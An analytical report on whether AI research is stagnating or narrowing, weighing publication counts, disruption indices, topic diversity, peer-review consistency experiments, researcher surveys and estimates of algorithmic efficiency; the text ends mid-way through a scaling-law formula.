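The volume of AI research is growing very fast. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, doubling about every 21 months. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) found that AI papers made up a fifth of everything posted in the first half of 2020 on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before formal publication. Within computer science, AI's share of papers rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025, according to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026).

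These figures measure effort. They rise when more people join the field, when researchers split one project into several papers, or when software makes papers quicker to write. ICLR accepted between 26 and 33 per cent of submissions throughout, but that doesn't necessarily mean quality kept pace. If organisers accept roughly the best-rated quarter to third of submissions, the acceptance rate will stay steady even if the average paper gets worse.

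In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named the mismatch between scientific output and progress the production-progress paradox. They write that the rate of publication across all of science grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed "by any available measure". They cite a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in which scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades and rated later ones about as highly as earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in money and staff. They also cite Matt Clancy's calculation that 90 per cent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 had appeared in the preceding 20 years, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. Another study they cite counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, as a rough gauge of how many ideas are in circulation, and found that the number stopped growing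 in the early 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. Nobel committees may be taking longer to recognise discoveries, for instance. The evidence is strongest for the claim that each unit of effort now yields less, but a field can still advance quickly when that happens. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) repeats an estimate that it takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, yet the doubling went on for decades. AI research could likewise be progressing rapidly despite falling returns per paper, because the number of researchers is rising so fast. On AI itself, Narayanan and Kapoor offer only an impression. They say that some researchers now put their names to nearly 100 papers a year, while the perceived pace of real progress "seems mostly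 flat".

### Why a larger field might change less

Johan Chu and James Evans, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite on ossification, offered an explanation for the paradox in 2021. They analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published more papers a year, the most-cited papers received a larger share of citations, the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining that list.

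Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Someone who read 50 ICLR submissions covered a tenth of the conference in 2017 and less than half of one per cent in 2025. Readers who cannot keep up rely on well-known papers, and authors present their work as an extension of those papers so that others will understand it. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile, where grains that fall one at a time occasionally set off an avalanche, but grains that fall so fast that each lands before the last has settled cause only small, continuous slides.

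Bretscher (2022), in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, finds this plausible but points out that Chu and Evans did not distinguish between kinds of paper. Some of the most-cited papers describe methods. Li and colleagues give the example of a 1976 paper on a technique for measuring protein, which is still among the most cited in molecular biology. Biologists still cite it because they still use the technique. So a field's list of most-cited papers may stay the same because the field has settled on good tools, even while its theories change.

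Parts of AI also changed their central methods while growing quickly. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, used a language model to sort abstracts by the design each paper relied on. Among papers on processing sequences of text, recurrent networks fell from 43 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in 2022, while transformers rose from nothing to 47 per cent. In computer vision, hand-designed image features fell from 45 per cent of papers in 2010 to 1 per cent in 2019, while deep neural networks rose from nothing to about 79 per cent. If the argument from size were right, we would expect few turnovers this large and fast in these fields. However, both were largely complete by 2022, and the number of papers has grown greatly since.

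### The disruption index

A measure called the disruption index aims at turnover more directly. If a paper displaces earlier work, later authors should cite the new paper and stop citing what it built on. For any given paper, an analyst calculates

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. D runs from −1 to +1. Suppose that 50 later papers cite a new method alone, 20 cite it together with the older work it drew on, and 130 cite only the older work. Then D is (50 − 20) / 200, or 0.15. If 20 papers cited the method alone and 50 cited it with the older work, D would be −0.15.

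A score of 0.15 puts a paper in the top 1 per cent. Li and colleagues found that nine landmark papers chosen by the editors of *Nature* averaged this score. They also report a survey in which 20 researchers named papers that had broken with earlier work and papers that had developed it. If one paper of each kind were picked at random, the index would rank the paper that broke with earlier work higher 83 per cent of the time. So the index agrees fairly well with expert opinion about famous papers.

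Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied it to papers published since 1945 and patents since 1980, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that average disruptiveness had declined steadily. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this result as evidence for their paradox. Critics led by Holst objected that missing data had produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so D equals exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. If properly recorded papers average 0.02 in every year, and the share without references falls from 10 to 3 per cent as databases improve, the overall average drops from about 0.12 to 0.05 without any change in the science. When the critics looked up 100 papers that their database listed without references, they found that 93 had some.

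Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by removing all papers listed without references from the critics' dataset. Average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. By the same measure, international collaboration grew by 7 points and team size by 28. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. The works without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 also appear in the database Park and colleagues had used for papers, and 45 of those have proper references there.

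This reply makes it hard to maintain that missing references explain the whole decline, although they may still have exaggerated it. Park and colleagues also mention in passing several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-moving fields, such as AI. We therefore can't infer what has happened in AI from a decline across science as a whole.

The index also works badly on AI's history. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention as an addition to recurrent networks. Three years later, the transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence, so few papers did more than the 2014 one to help replace recurrent networks. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues calculate its score as 0.10, which is positive but below the average for the *Nature* landmarks. Authors often cite a new method together with the older work it drew on, if only to explain what it replaces,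 and every paper that does so adds to b and lowers the score.

The same calculation gives Google's BERT a score of −0.06. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues could not score the transformer paper itself because OpenAlex, the open research catalogue they used, splits the paper's record into fragments. They also tried three versions of the index on language research as a whole, and all three stayed close to zero while transformers replaced recurrent networks. Since the index stayed flat during the clearest recent turnover in AI, a flat line cannot show that turnover has stopped. The same doubt applies to Huang's finding, based on a related measure, that disruptiveness at ICLR was roughly flat from 2017 to 2025.

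High scores can mislead too. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that about 74 per cent of the citations that raise a paper's score come from papers that cite neither the work it built on nor the work that built on it. Many of these citations come from researchers in other fields who use the paper as a ready-made tool. They would never have cited its predecessors anyway, so the paper has not displaced earlier work. Fang and Evans conclude that part of the apparent decline in innovation is a shift from advances within fields to the reuse of ideas between them.

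### How varied AI research is

To measure the variety of AI research, Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers from the 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They identified several hundred topics in these papers with a program that groups words by how often they occur together. They then measured diversity by how evenly the papers spread across the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

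Measures of diversity that account for how many papers each topic attracts rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The measure based only on differences between topics mostly rose too, but levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues describe the levelling off as stagnation. They got broadly similar results when they repeated the analysis with another way of identifying AI papers, another topic program, and equal numbers of papers from each year. In some versions of the analysis, diversity declined slightly at the end. But AI research was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012, even though deep learning had taken over.

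This is possible because researchers can use the same method on different topics. Medical imaging, recommendation systems and self-driving cars are separate topics even if everyone who works on them uses neural networks. The rise after 2012 may largely reflect the spread of one method to many uses. Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about how many methods the field is exploring, which topic counts measure only indirectly.

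Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company involvement. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each group so that group size would not affect the result. Company research was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning. They did less work on health, ethics, and older approaches such as symbolic and evolutionary methods.

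The pattern was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published. Companies still tended to be narrower on the measures that adjust for the number of papers, but only three of the twelve estimates on those measures were statistically significant. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. The margins of error are wide, but narrowness may be related as much to being at the centre of the field as to being a company.

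### Where computer scientists have moved

Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough attracts so much attention that the field uses up the variety it needs for the next one. They accept that convergence can be efficient, as it is in Kuhn's normal science, but they question whether enough other ideas survive for someone to develop a successor. James Evans co-authored this paper, the 2021 study with Chu and the paper with Fang, so the three sources are not fully independent.

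Researchers picked out the ten words that best distinguished each paper's abstract from others of the same year. They then measured how unevenly these keywords were distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. The keyword Gini stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then reached 0.33 within eight years. For comparison, if four topics split 100 papers into 10, 20, 30 and 40, the Gini is 0.25, and if the split is 10, 15, 25 and 50, it is about 0.33. Citations also became more concentrated, with their Gini rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

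These figures describe computer science as a whole, and the growth of AI could produce them even if AI research itself had not narrowed. Suppose that AI, computer systems and theory each have ten equally popular topics. AI's share of papers rises from 40 to 55 per cent, while systems falls from 40 to 30 and theory from 20 to 15. The Gini coefficient across all 30 topics then doubles from 0.13 to 0.27, though AI research is as varied as before. The keyword result is good evidence that computer scientists have turned to AI, but not that AI researchers are working on fewer ideas.

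Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They labelled each author AI, systems or theory each year by the field in which that person published most, and counted a switch whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 switches, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. More than half of all computer science papers are now in AI, but random switching would give it a smaller share of switches than of papers, because people already in AI cannot switch into it. If authors drew new labels at random every year, with chances of 50 per cent for AI, 35 for systems and 15 for theory, about 41 per cent of switches would end in AI.

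We can also show that the figure is high without guessing at shares. Every switch into AI starts in another field, so at most 46.19 per cent of switches can have started in AI. Therefore, at least 70,000 more switches went into AI than out of it.

Researchers have switched into AI more often than out of it, but this is weak evidence about conformity. The total covers the whole period since 1990, so it cannot by itself show a rush after 2017. Someone who publishes one paper a year and alternates between robotics and computer networks is counted as switching every year. The AI label also covers fuzzy logic, handwriting recognition and QR codes, so a researcher who moves into AI may not be moving to the transformer.

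Lu and colleagues find that the chance of moving into AI peaks at an age of 31.8, which they define as the number of years since a researcher's first publication. Most people at that stage are in their fifties, but Lu and colleagues describe the typical switcher as mid-career based on this figure.

### Counting ideas as nouns

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust themselves depends on how Lu and colleagues count ideas, which is to treat every noun in a title or abstract as one. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. They count a noun as born when it first becomes stable and as dead after three years without being stable, though it can revive later.

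The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, and fell back each time. Nouns also dropped out of use in waves, sometimes after a delay. The number of nouns in use followed an S-shaped curve in each period and then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and sharply after the transformer. Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in structural biology. New nouns surged there as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, matured in the 2010s, and again, more weakly, after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

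Counting new nouns is a poor way to measure new ideas. "Attention", "transformer" and "diffusion" were ordinary words long before AI researchers gave them their present meanings, so the count could miss three of the field's most important recent ideas. It also treats the name of a dataset or a disease as an idea once enough papers mention it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which would include "attention mechanism". That weakens the objection, but a phrase count still measures new vocabulary. Researchers can give an old method a new name, or change their minds about a method without inventing any new terms.

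The fixed threshold of ten papers is also a problem because rare words are more likely to reach it when a field doubles in size, even if researchers are no more inventive. Breakthroughs attract many new papers, so part of the surge in nouns after each one may be due to growth alone. Even taken at face value, the counts are more favorable to AI than the study's title suggests. AI gained more new nouns than the rest of computer science and lost fewer, and its lead in new nouns widened with each wave.

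The decline at the end of the record falls in the years with the least complete data. Lu and colleagues used a copy of OpenAlex from December 2025. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if at least ten papers also use it in 2025, and catalogues can take months to add new papers. Suppose that 11 papers used a noun in 2024 and 11 used it in 2025, but the copy contained only four-fifths of the 2025 papers. The copy would show about nine papers using the noun in 2025, so the noun would drop out of the count for 2024. The test cannot work for 2025 because it requires papers from 2026.

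Missing papers do not explain everything, because the dip after AlexNet came years before the data ran out, and the same method shows new nouns increasing in structural biology from 2024. But the evidence for the earlier dip is also weak. Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with six adjustable parameters to the AlexNet period, 2012 to 2017, which has only six yearly values, so the curve could fit almost any six values. They say that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite conclusion. So far, the claim that each breakthrough exhausts itself faster than the last is little more than an interesting hypothesis.

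Their theory also assumes that breakthroughs come from combining varied ideas. Li and colleagues dispute this. In a study of 41 million papers, they found that papers that cited unusual combinations of sources tended to score lower on the disruption index. They argue that breakthroughs more often come from people who study a dominant idea closely and find a better substitute for it. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, for example, had only seven references, all standard works in logic and mathematics. The transformer also fits this account, since it came from people working on machine translation, where recurrent networks were already standard. If Li and colleagues are right, the many researchers working on the transformer may be well placed to replace it. However, their evidence relies on the disruption index, so the index's faults also affect their findings.

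### A simulation of reciprocal review

Lu and colleagues fear that reciprocal review, one response to the growing number of papers, will narrow research further. ICLR and several other venues now use this policy, which requires people who submit more papers to review more. The policy is understandable given that reviewers' stated confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 reviews. Some of that fall may come from a change in the sample, which contains only ICLR reviews up to 2020 but also covers dozens of other conferences and workshops in later years.

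The policy is too recent to study in real data, so they simulated it with 100 scientists, whose interests are points on a flat map. Five prolific scientists start close together and submit about 20 papers each per round. The other 95 start far apart and submit about two each. Three reviewers score every paper and mark it down if it is far from their own tastes. The top-scoring quarter of papers are accepted, and authors shift their interests towards the topics of their accepted papers.

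When submissions don't affect reviewing duties, the five prolific scientists make up 5 per cent of the reviewer pool. With moderate reciprocity, each of them has a weight of 61 in the draw for reviewers, compared with 7 for an ordinary scientist, so the five make up about 31 per cent of the pool before any matching by topic. Accepted papers then cluster around these five scientists' tastes, and cluster more tightly as reciprocity increases.

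This outcome follows almost directly from the simulation's assumptions. Distance from the reviewer's taste counts 7.5 times as heavily as the measure of quality, the prolific scientists have similar tastes from the start, and no reviewer ever rewards a paper for being different. Lu and colleagues present the simulation only as proof that the effect can occur. To learn whether it does, we would need to know how strongly real reviewers prefer work like their own.

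### Late citations and missing papers

Citations take years to accumulate. The version of the disruption index that Park and colleagues use counts citations over five years, so nobody could have calculated it for the 2017 transformer paper before 2022. As of December 2026, complete scores exist only for papers published up to 2021. They exclude all research published since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

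Ustyuzhanin and colleagues try to avoid the delay by reading abstracts. They used a language model to identify papers that took recurrent networks for granted, and set an alarm to go off when the share of such papers rose well above its earlier level. It went off in early 2016, five quarters before the transformer appeared. But it was triggered by reliance on recurrent networks climbing to about 61 per cent of the relevant papers, so a popular method that nobody was about to replace would have set it off too. They have tried the approach on only two shifts, both chosen because the outcome was already known.

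Even in complete citation data, a paper's falling share of citations can mean that a field has either abandoned its idea or fully adopted it. Lu and colleagues report that the transformer paper's share of citations has peaked and declined, although researchers still use transformers. The sociologist Robert Merton called this effect "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people no longer cite its source.

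The record also omits work that companies keep private. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's architecture, size or training method. Klinger and colleagues had already warned that firms might withhold results, though they expected the missing work to be mostly applied. Leading developers now also withhold the designs and training methods of their best models, which are central to judging whether AI's methods have stalled.

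The absence of companies' unpublished research could bias the record in either direction. If companies are hiding new architectures, turnover is faster than it appears from published papers. If they are mostly hiding refinements of the transformer, published research looks more varied than the work that receives most of the money.

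## What peer review rewards and what researchers say

AI's main conferences decide which papers get wide attention, and young researchers' careers depend on those decisions. If reviewers regularly rejected unusual work, the field could narrow even when many researchers wanted to try something new. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and the results are the clearest evidence of how reviewers decide.

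### Two committees, one set of papers

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014 and sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, as they recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

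| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows how often two committees would disagree if each accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random, which is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. The real committees disagreed less often, but they were still closer to chance than to full agreement. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least on the most prestigious places. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

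Many of these disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of split papers what the other committee had written, they answered 48 per cent of the time that the paper could have gone either way. But for 24 papers, one committee was unanimously in favour and the other unanimously against. Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to reviewers' personal opinions. They divided each 2014 score into the part all reviewers shared, the reviewer's general generosity, and their personal opinion of the paper. Once they removed generosity, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation.

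The noise does not seem to have grown with the field. *The Review Lottery* (Feilian Huang, 2026) used public ICLR scores to separate paper quality from reviewer noise, then simulated two committees for each paper. It estimated that the committees would disagree 20 to 25 per cent of the time, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. That is probably a little low, since the method also underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

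### What randomness means for unusual papers

These experiments measured how often two committees disagreed, so they could not have detected a bias that both committees shared. If every NeurIPS reviewer rejected any paper that criticised transformers, the two committees would agree on all of those papers.

Randomness may even protect unusual work. Suppose that reviewers dislike unfamiliar methods, so an unusual paper has a 15 per cent chance of acceptance at each conference, while a conventional paper of equal merit has a 25 per cent chance. After three attempts, 39 per cent of the unusual papers would be accepted, compared with 58 per cent of the conventional ones. If reviewers had the same dislike but always made consistent decisions, they might reject the unusual papers every time. Cortes and Lawrence make this point when they warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake.

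However, randomness also changes which projects are worth starting. A researcher who spends a year on one ambitious paper with a 25 per cent chance of acceptance will probably have no accepted paper at the next conference. A colleague who writes four modest papers with the same chance each has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A noisy process can therefore push people towards small, safe projects even if no reviewer is biased against large, risky ones.

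Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers, those with higher scores had collected more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

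Some evidence suggests that reviewers themselves conform. Gao and colleagues, cited by Feilian Huang, studied a language-research conference and found that reviewers moved their scores towards those of the other reviewers after seeing them. But a large randomised trial found no evidence that whoever opens the discussion influences the outcome.

### Review scores and disruptive papers at ICLR

Another researcher, Fan Huang, used the same ICLR records to ask whether reviewers favour or punish papers that later change the direction of research. The study covers all 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 and uses the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM), which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn published earlier in 2026.

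The EDM starts from the network of citations among ICLR papers. A program takes many random walks through this network, following the direction of the citations, and learns two lists of 100 numbers for each paper. One list, p, represents the earlier work that the paper draws on. The other, f, represents the later work that draws on the paper. The score is

Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

The fraction is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A paper scores near 0 if the research that follows it resembles the research it built on, and near 1 if the two are very different. With lists of only two numbers, a paper with p = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 0.6) would score 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If f were (0, 1), it would score 1.

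Huang obtained disruptiveness scores for 22,302 papers and found almost no correlation (−0.003) between these and the papers' average review scores. The average disruptiveness score was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected papers.

Fan Huang also singled out 1,119 papers that were in the most disruptive tenth and had received either low or sharply divided reviews. ICLR rejected 83.7 per cent of them. Most of these papers are in the group because reviewers gave them low marks, and papers with low marks usually get rejected, disruptive or not, so the figure does not show that the conference rejects its best ideas. A fairer comparison uses every paper in the most disruptive tenth. Huang's figures imply that about 63 per cent of those failed to get in, compared with 61.5 per cent of all papers with a score. Feilian Huang's breakdown of the same records shows that authors had withdrawn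 7,474 of the 24,900 papers that Fan Huang counts as rejected.

If reviewers suppressed new ideas, disruptive papers would get lower scores and the correlation would be negative, whereas it would be positive if reviewers were good at finding new ideas. A correlation of zero is evidence against both views, if the EDM measures disruptiveness.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. When Huang generated the random walks in a different order and took fewer of them, the new rankings of papers had a slightly negative correlation with the originals. If such a minor change can scramble the rankings, a zero correlation with review scores may only mean that the rankings are mostly noise. The rankings were more stable when Huang repeated the calculation with different random starting points, correlating at about 0.55. If that were their reliability, and review scores were about as reliable, as the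 NeurIPS experiments suggest, a true correlation of −0.3 would shrink to roughly −0.17, which would still be unmistakable in a sample this large. Another reason for doubt is that the EDM put an award-winning 2021 paper that helped to shape modern image generators in the bottom third.

The data have another gap. Huang counted only citations between ICLR submissions, and found that 71 per cent of the rejected papers never reappeared on arXiv or at another venue. If a good idea disappeared after rejection, nobody cited it, so the paper could not score as disruptive.

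Huang's comparison of topics is more suggestive. Reviewers were generous to fashionable subjects, such as text-to-video generation and vision transformers, relative to how disruptive the papers later proved. They were harsher on quantum machine learning and on methods that let a model choose its own training examples. This fits the idea that reviewers follow fashion. But reviewers also favoured state space models, one of the main rivals to the transformer, so the transformer's dominance does not seem to come from ICLR reviewers being hostile to its competitors.

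Huang's finding that average disruptiveness stayed roughly flat is also uncertain. The yearly average was highest in 2017, at 0.823, and lowest in 2024, at 0.747, a gap of about two-thirds of the typical spread between papers. Neither end of the series is very reliable, because the 2017 figure comes from a small conference and the latest figures come from papers that have had little time to attract citations.

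Language models may change which papers peer review accepts. Feilian Huang cites an estimate that they had substantially modified about 11 per cent of the text of ICLR reviews in 2024. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes a test in which a GPT model ranked conference papers by comparing them in pairs. At every conference tested, the papers it ranked highest were closer in topic to other submissions than the papers human reviewers had ranked highest. Human reviewers thus favoured unusual topics more than the model's rankings did, though an unusual topic isn't necessarily a new idea.

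### What surveys have asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 who responded, 67 per cent were mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

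Critics of the transformer often cite this result, but the question's wording makes it hard to interpret. Developers have never relied on scaling alone, so someone could expect the next few changes in training to produce AGI from a transformer and still answer "unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the question was about large language models, but AAAI's question was broader. The article also mentions that some respondents pointed out that GPT-5 had not yet appeared. OpenAI released it later that year.

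The sample is another problem, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55 per cent chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* attributes a similar view to most of those surveyed, but on AAAI's figures about a third of the full sample gave that answer. People who work on symbolic methods may also have been especially keen to answer the reasoning questions.

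Even so, the survey makes it less plausible that most researchers follow the crowd because they believe it is right, since so many doubt where it is heading. They may work on the dominant approach because it is useful for their present purposes, or because that is where the jobs and publications are. We cannot tell which motive applies from their answers to a question about AGI.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 assessment by a long-running Stanford study that scaling is reaching its limits. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the same month that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. That survey was about danger, but people who thought the field had stalled would have less reason to want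 it slowed.

Experts also have a mixed record at picking the next approach. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose as many as they liked. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), 47.9 per cent chose cognitive science. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6 per cent, just ahead of faster hardware and large datasets. Those three produced most of the following decade's progress. The experts had not dismissed them, but had not singled them out either, even though AlexNet won its contest at about the time of the survey. Today's experts could be just as wrong about the transformer's prospects, in either direction.

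### Critics, defenders and what they have at stake

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, has made the most detailed complaint about conformity. In a 2025 talk that VentureBeat reported, he said that record funding had narrowed research because investors want returns and researchers need to stand out. He said that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that "three or four other groups" are working on something very similar, so people rush out papers for fear that a rival will publish first. In Kitcher's model, such competition drives researchers away from crowded topics, but Jones describes them staying on those topics and working faster.

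Jones compared the present to the years just before 2017, when researchers were still refining the recurrent networks that the transformer was about to replace. He and his colleagues developed the transformer without pressure from managers to publish or pursue a particular project. Jones doubts that people hired on million-dollar salaries feel as free to try speculative ideas.

Jones also has a commercial interest in this argument, because he is co-founder and chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that recruits researchers by promising them this freedom. His main example, Sakana's "continuous thought machine", only partly supports his case. The employee who proposed it expected that other employers would have discouraged the idea, but NeurIPS singled out the finished work for special mention. In this case, the obstacle was getting time to work on an unusual idea rather than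 getting it past reviewers. Jones accepts that transformer research remains valuable, and argues only that a field with so much money can afford to explore more.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and predicted another age of research from 2026. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. This prediction suits the company he now runs, Safe Superintelligence, which asks investors to fund research before it has a product. It also implies that the field can change direction when scaling stops producing large gains, a more hopeful view than Jones's.

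Yann LeCun, who built LeNet and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has long promoted a rival design that learns by predicting abstract descriptions of a scene instead of the next word. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, argued in 2023 that improving language models step by step would not produce it. He leads SingularityNET, which is developing a system that combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary search. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, went further in 2024 and said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The prize rewards progress on a test that he designed to expose the weaknesses of language models.

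The defenders have even more money at stake. Fortune quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested that it could arrive as early as 2026. The magazine adds that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake and could only "double down". He offered no evidence about what the companies' leaders privately believe. Russell has no such investment to protect, but he has spent much of his career on probabilistic and logical methods.

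These interests don't show that anyone is insincere. People who believe in an approach tend to found or join companies built on it, so we would expect most prominent people in the debate to have a stake whichever side is right. Their testimony is most useful where it describes something they have seen. Jones knows what it was like to work at Google in 2017 and what job applicants tell him now, but he has no special knowledge of whether a better design exists, and neither do Altman or LeCun.

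The two camps are also closer than they sound. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp as expecting AGI from present methods at sufficient scale, "with incremental architectural improvements along the way". The other camp includes researchers who think that better architectures or new ways of training would be enough, so someone who wants a substantially improved transformer could belong to either.

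### Money behind other approaches

Investors have put large sums into researchers who want to work outside the mainstream, which would not have happened if the field were completely conformist. Safe Superintelligence, the company of AlexNet co-author Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by the time of his interview. LeCun, who built LeNet, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which announced about $1 billion of funding in March 2026. Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, has also found backers for such research at Sakana.

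Their share of the money is still small. According to Live Science, generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024. The $4 billion that Sutskever and LeCun raised over nearly two years is about 7 per cent of that total, and a far smaller fraction of what the largest companies spend on hardware. Even this may overstate the support for alternatives, because Safe Superintelligence has not disclosed its methods and may well be using transformers. How investors treat founders this famous is also a poor guide to how they would treat an unknown researcher with an equally unusual idea.

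A small share might be enough if researchers could recognise a better design from cheap experiments. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, raises the possibility that a new paradigm would show its advantage only at large scale. In that case, a few billion dollars would pay for many small trials of new designs but very few at the scale where a successor to the transformer might outperform it.

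## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency from released models

The main evidence against stagnation is that developers keep matching older models with far less training compute. The AI Futures Project relied on this evidence in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In most recent estimates, the compute needed falls several-fold a year, though the estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold. They cover everything that reduces the compute needed, including much that nobody would call a new idea.

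### Fixing a threshold or fitting a curve

One method tracks the least compute that anyone has used to reach a given score on a test. An analyst lists the models that have reached the score and keeps those that used less compute than every earlier one. A line through the remaining models shows how fast the compute needed to reach the score is falling.

Aaron Scher gives a simple example in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The Chinese company Alibaba released a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after its larger Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests and took about a tenth of the training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor R in m months, the annual factor is

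R^(12/m)

which here is 10^1.6, or about 40. The time it takes for the requirement to halve is

h = m × ln 2 / ln R

or about 2.3 months. A halving time h converts back into an annual factor of 2^(12/h). So a halving time of 12 months means a twofold saving each year, 8 months means 2.8-fold, and 2 months means 64-fold. Short gaps between models magnify errors. If the newer Qwen model had needed a fifth of the compute instead of a tenth, the annual factor would have been 13 instead of 40.

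The other method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

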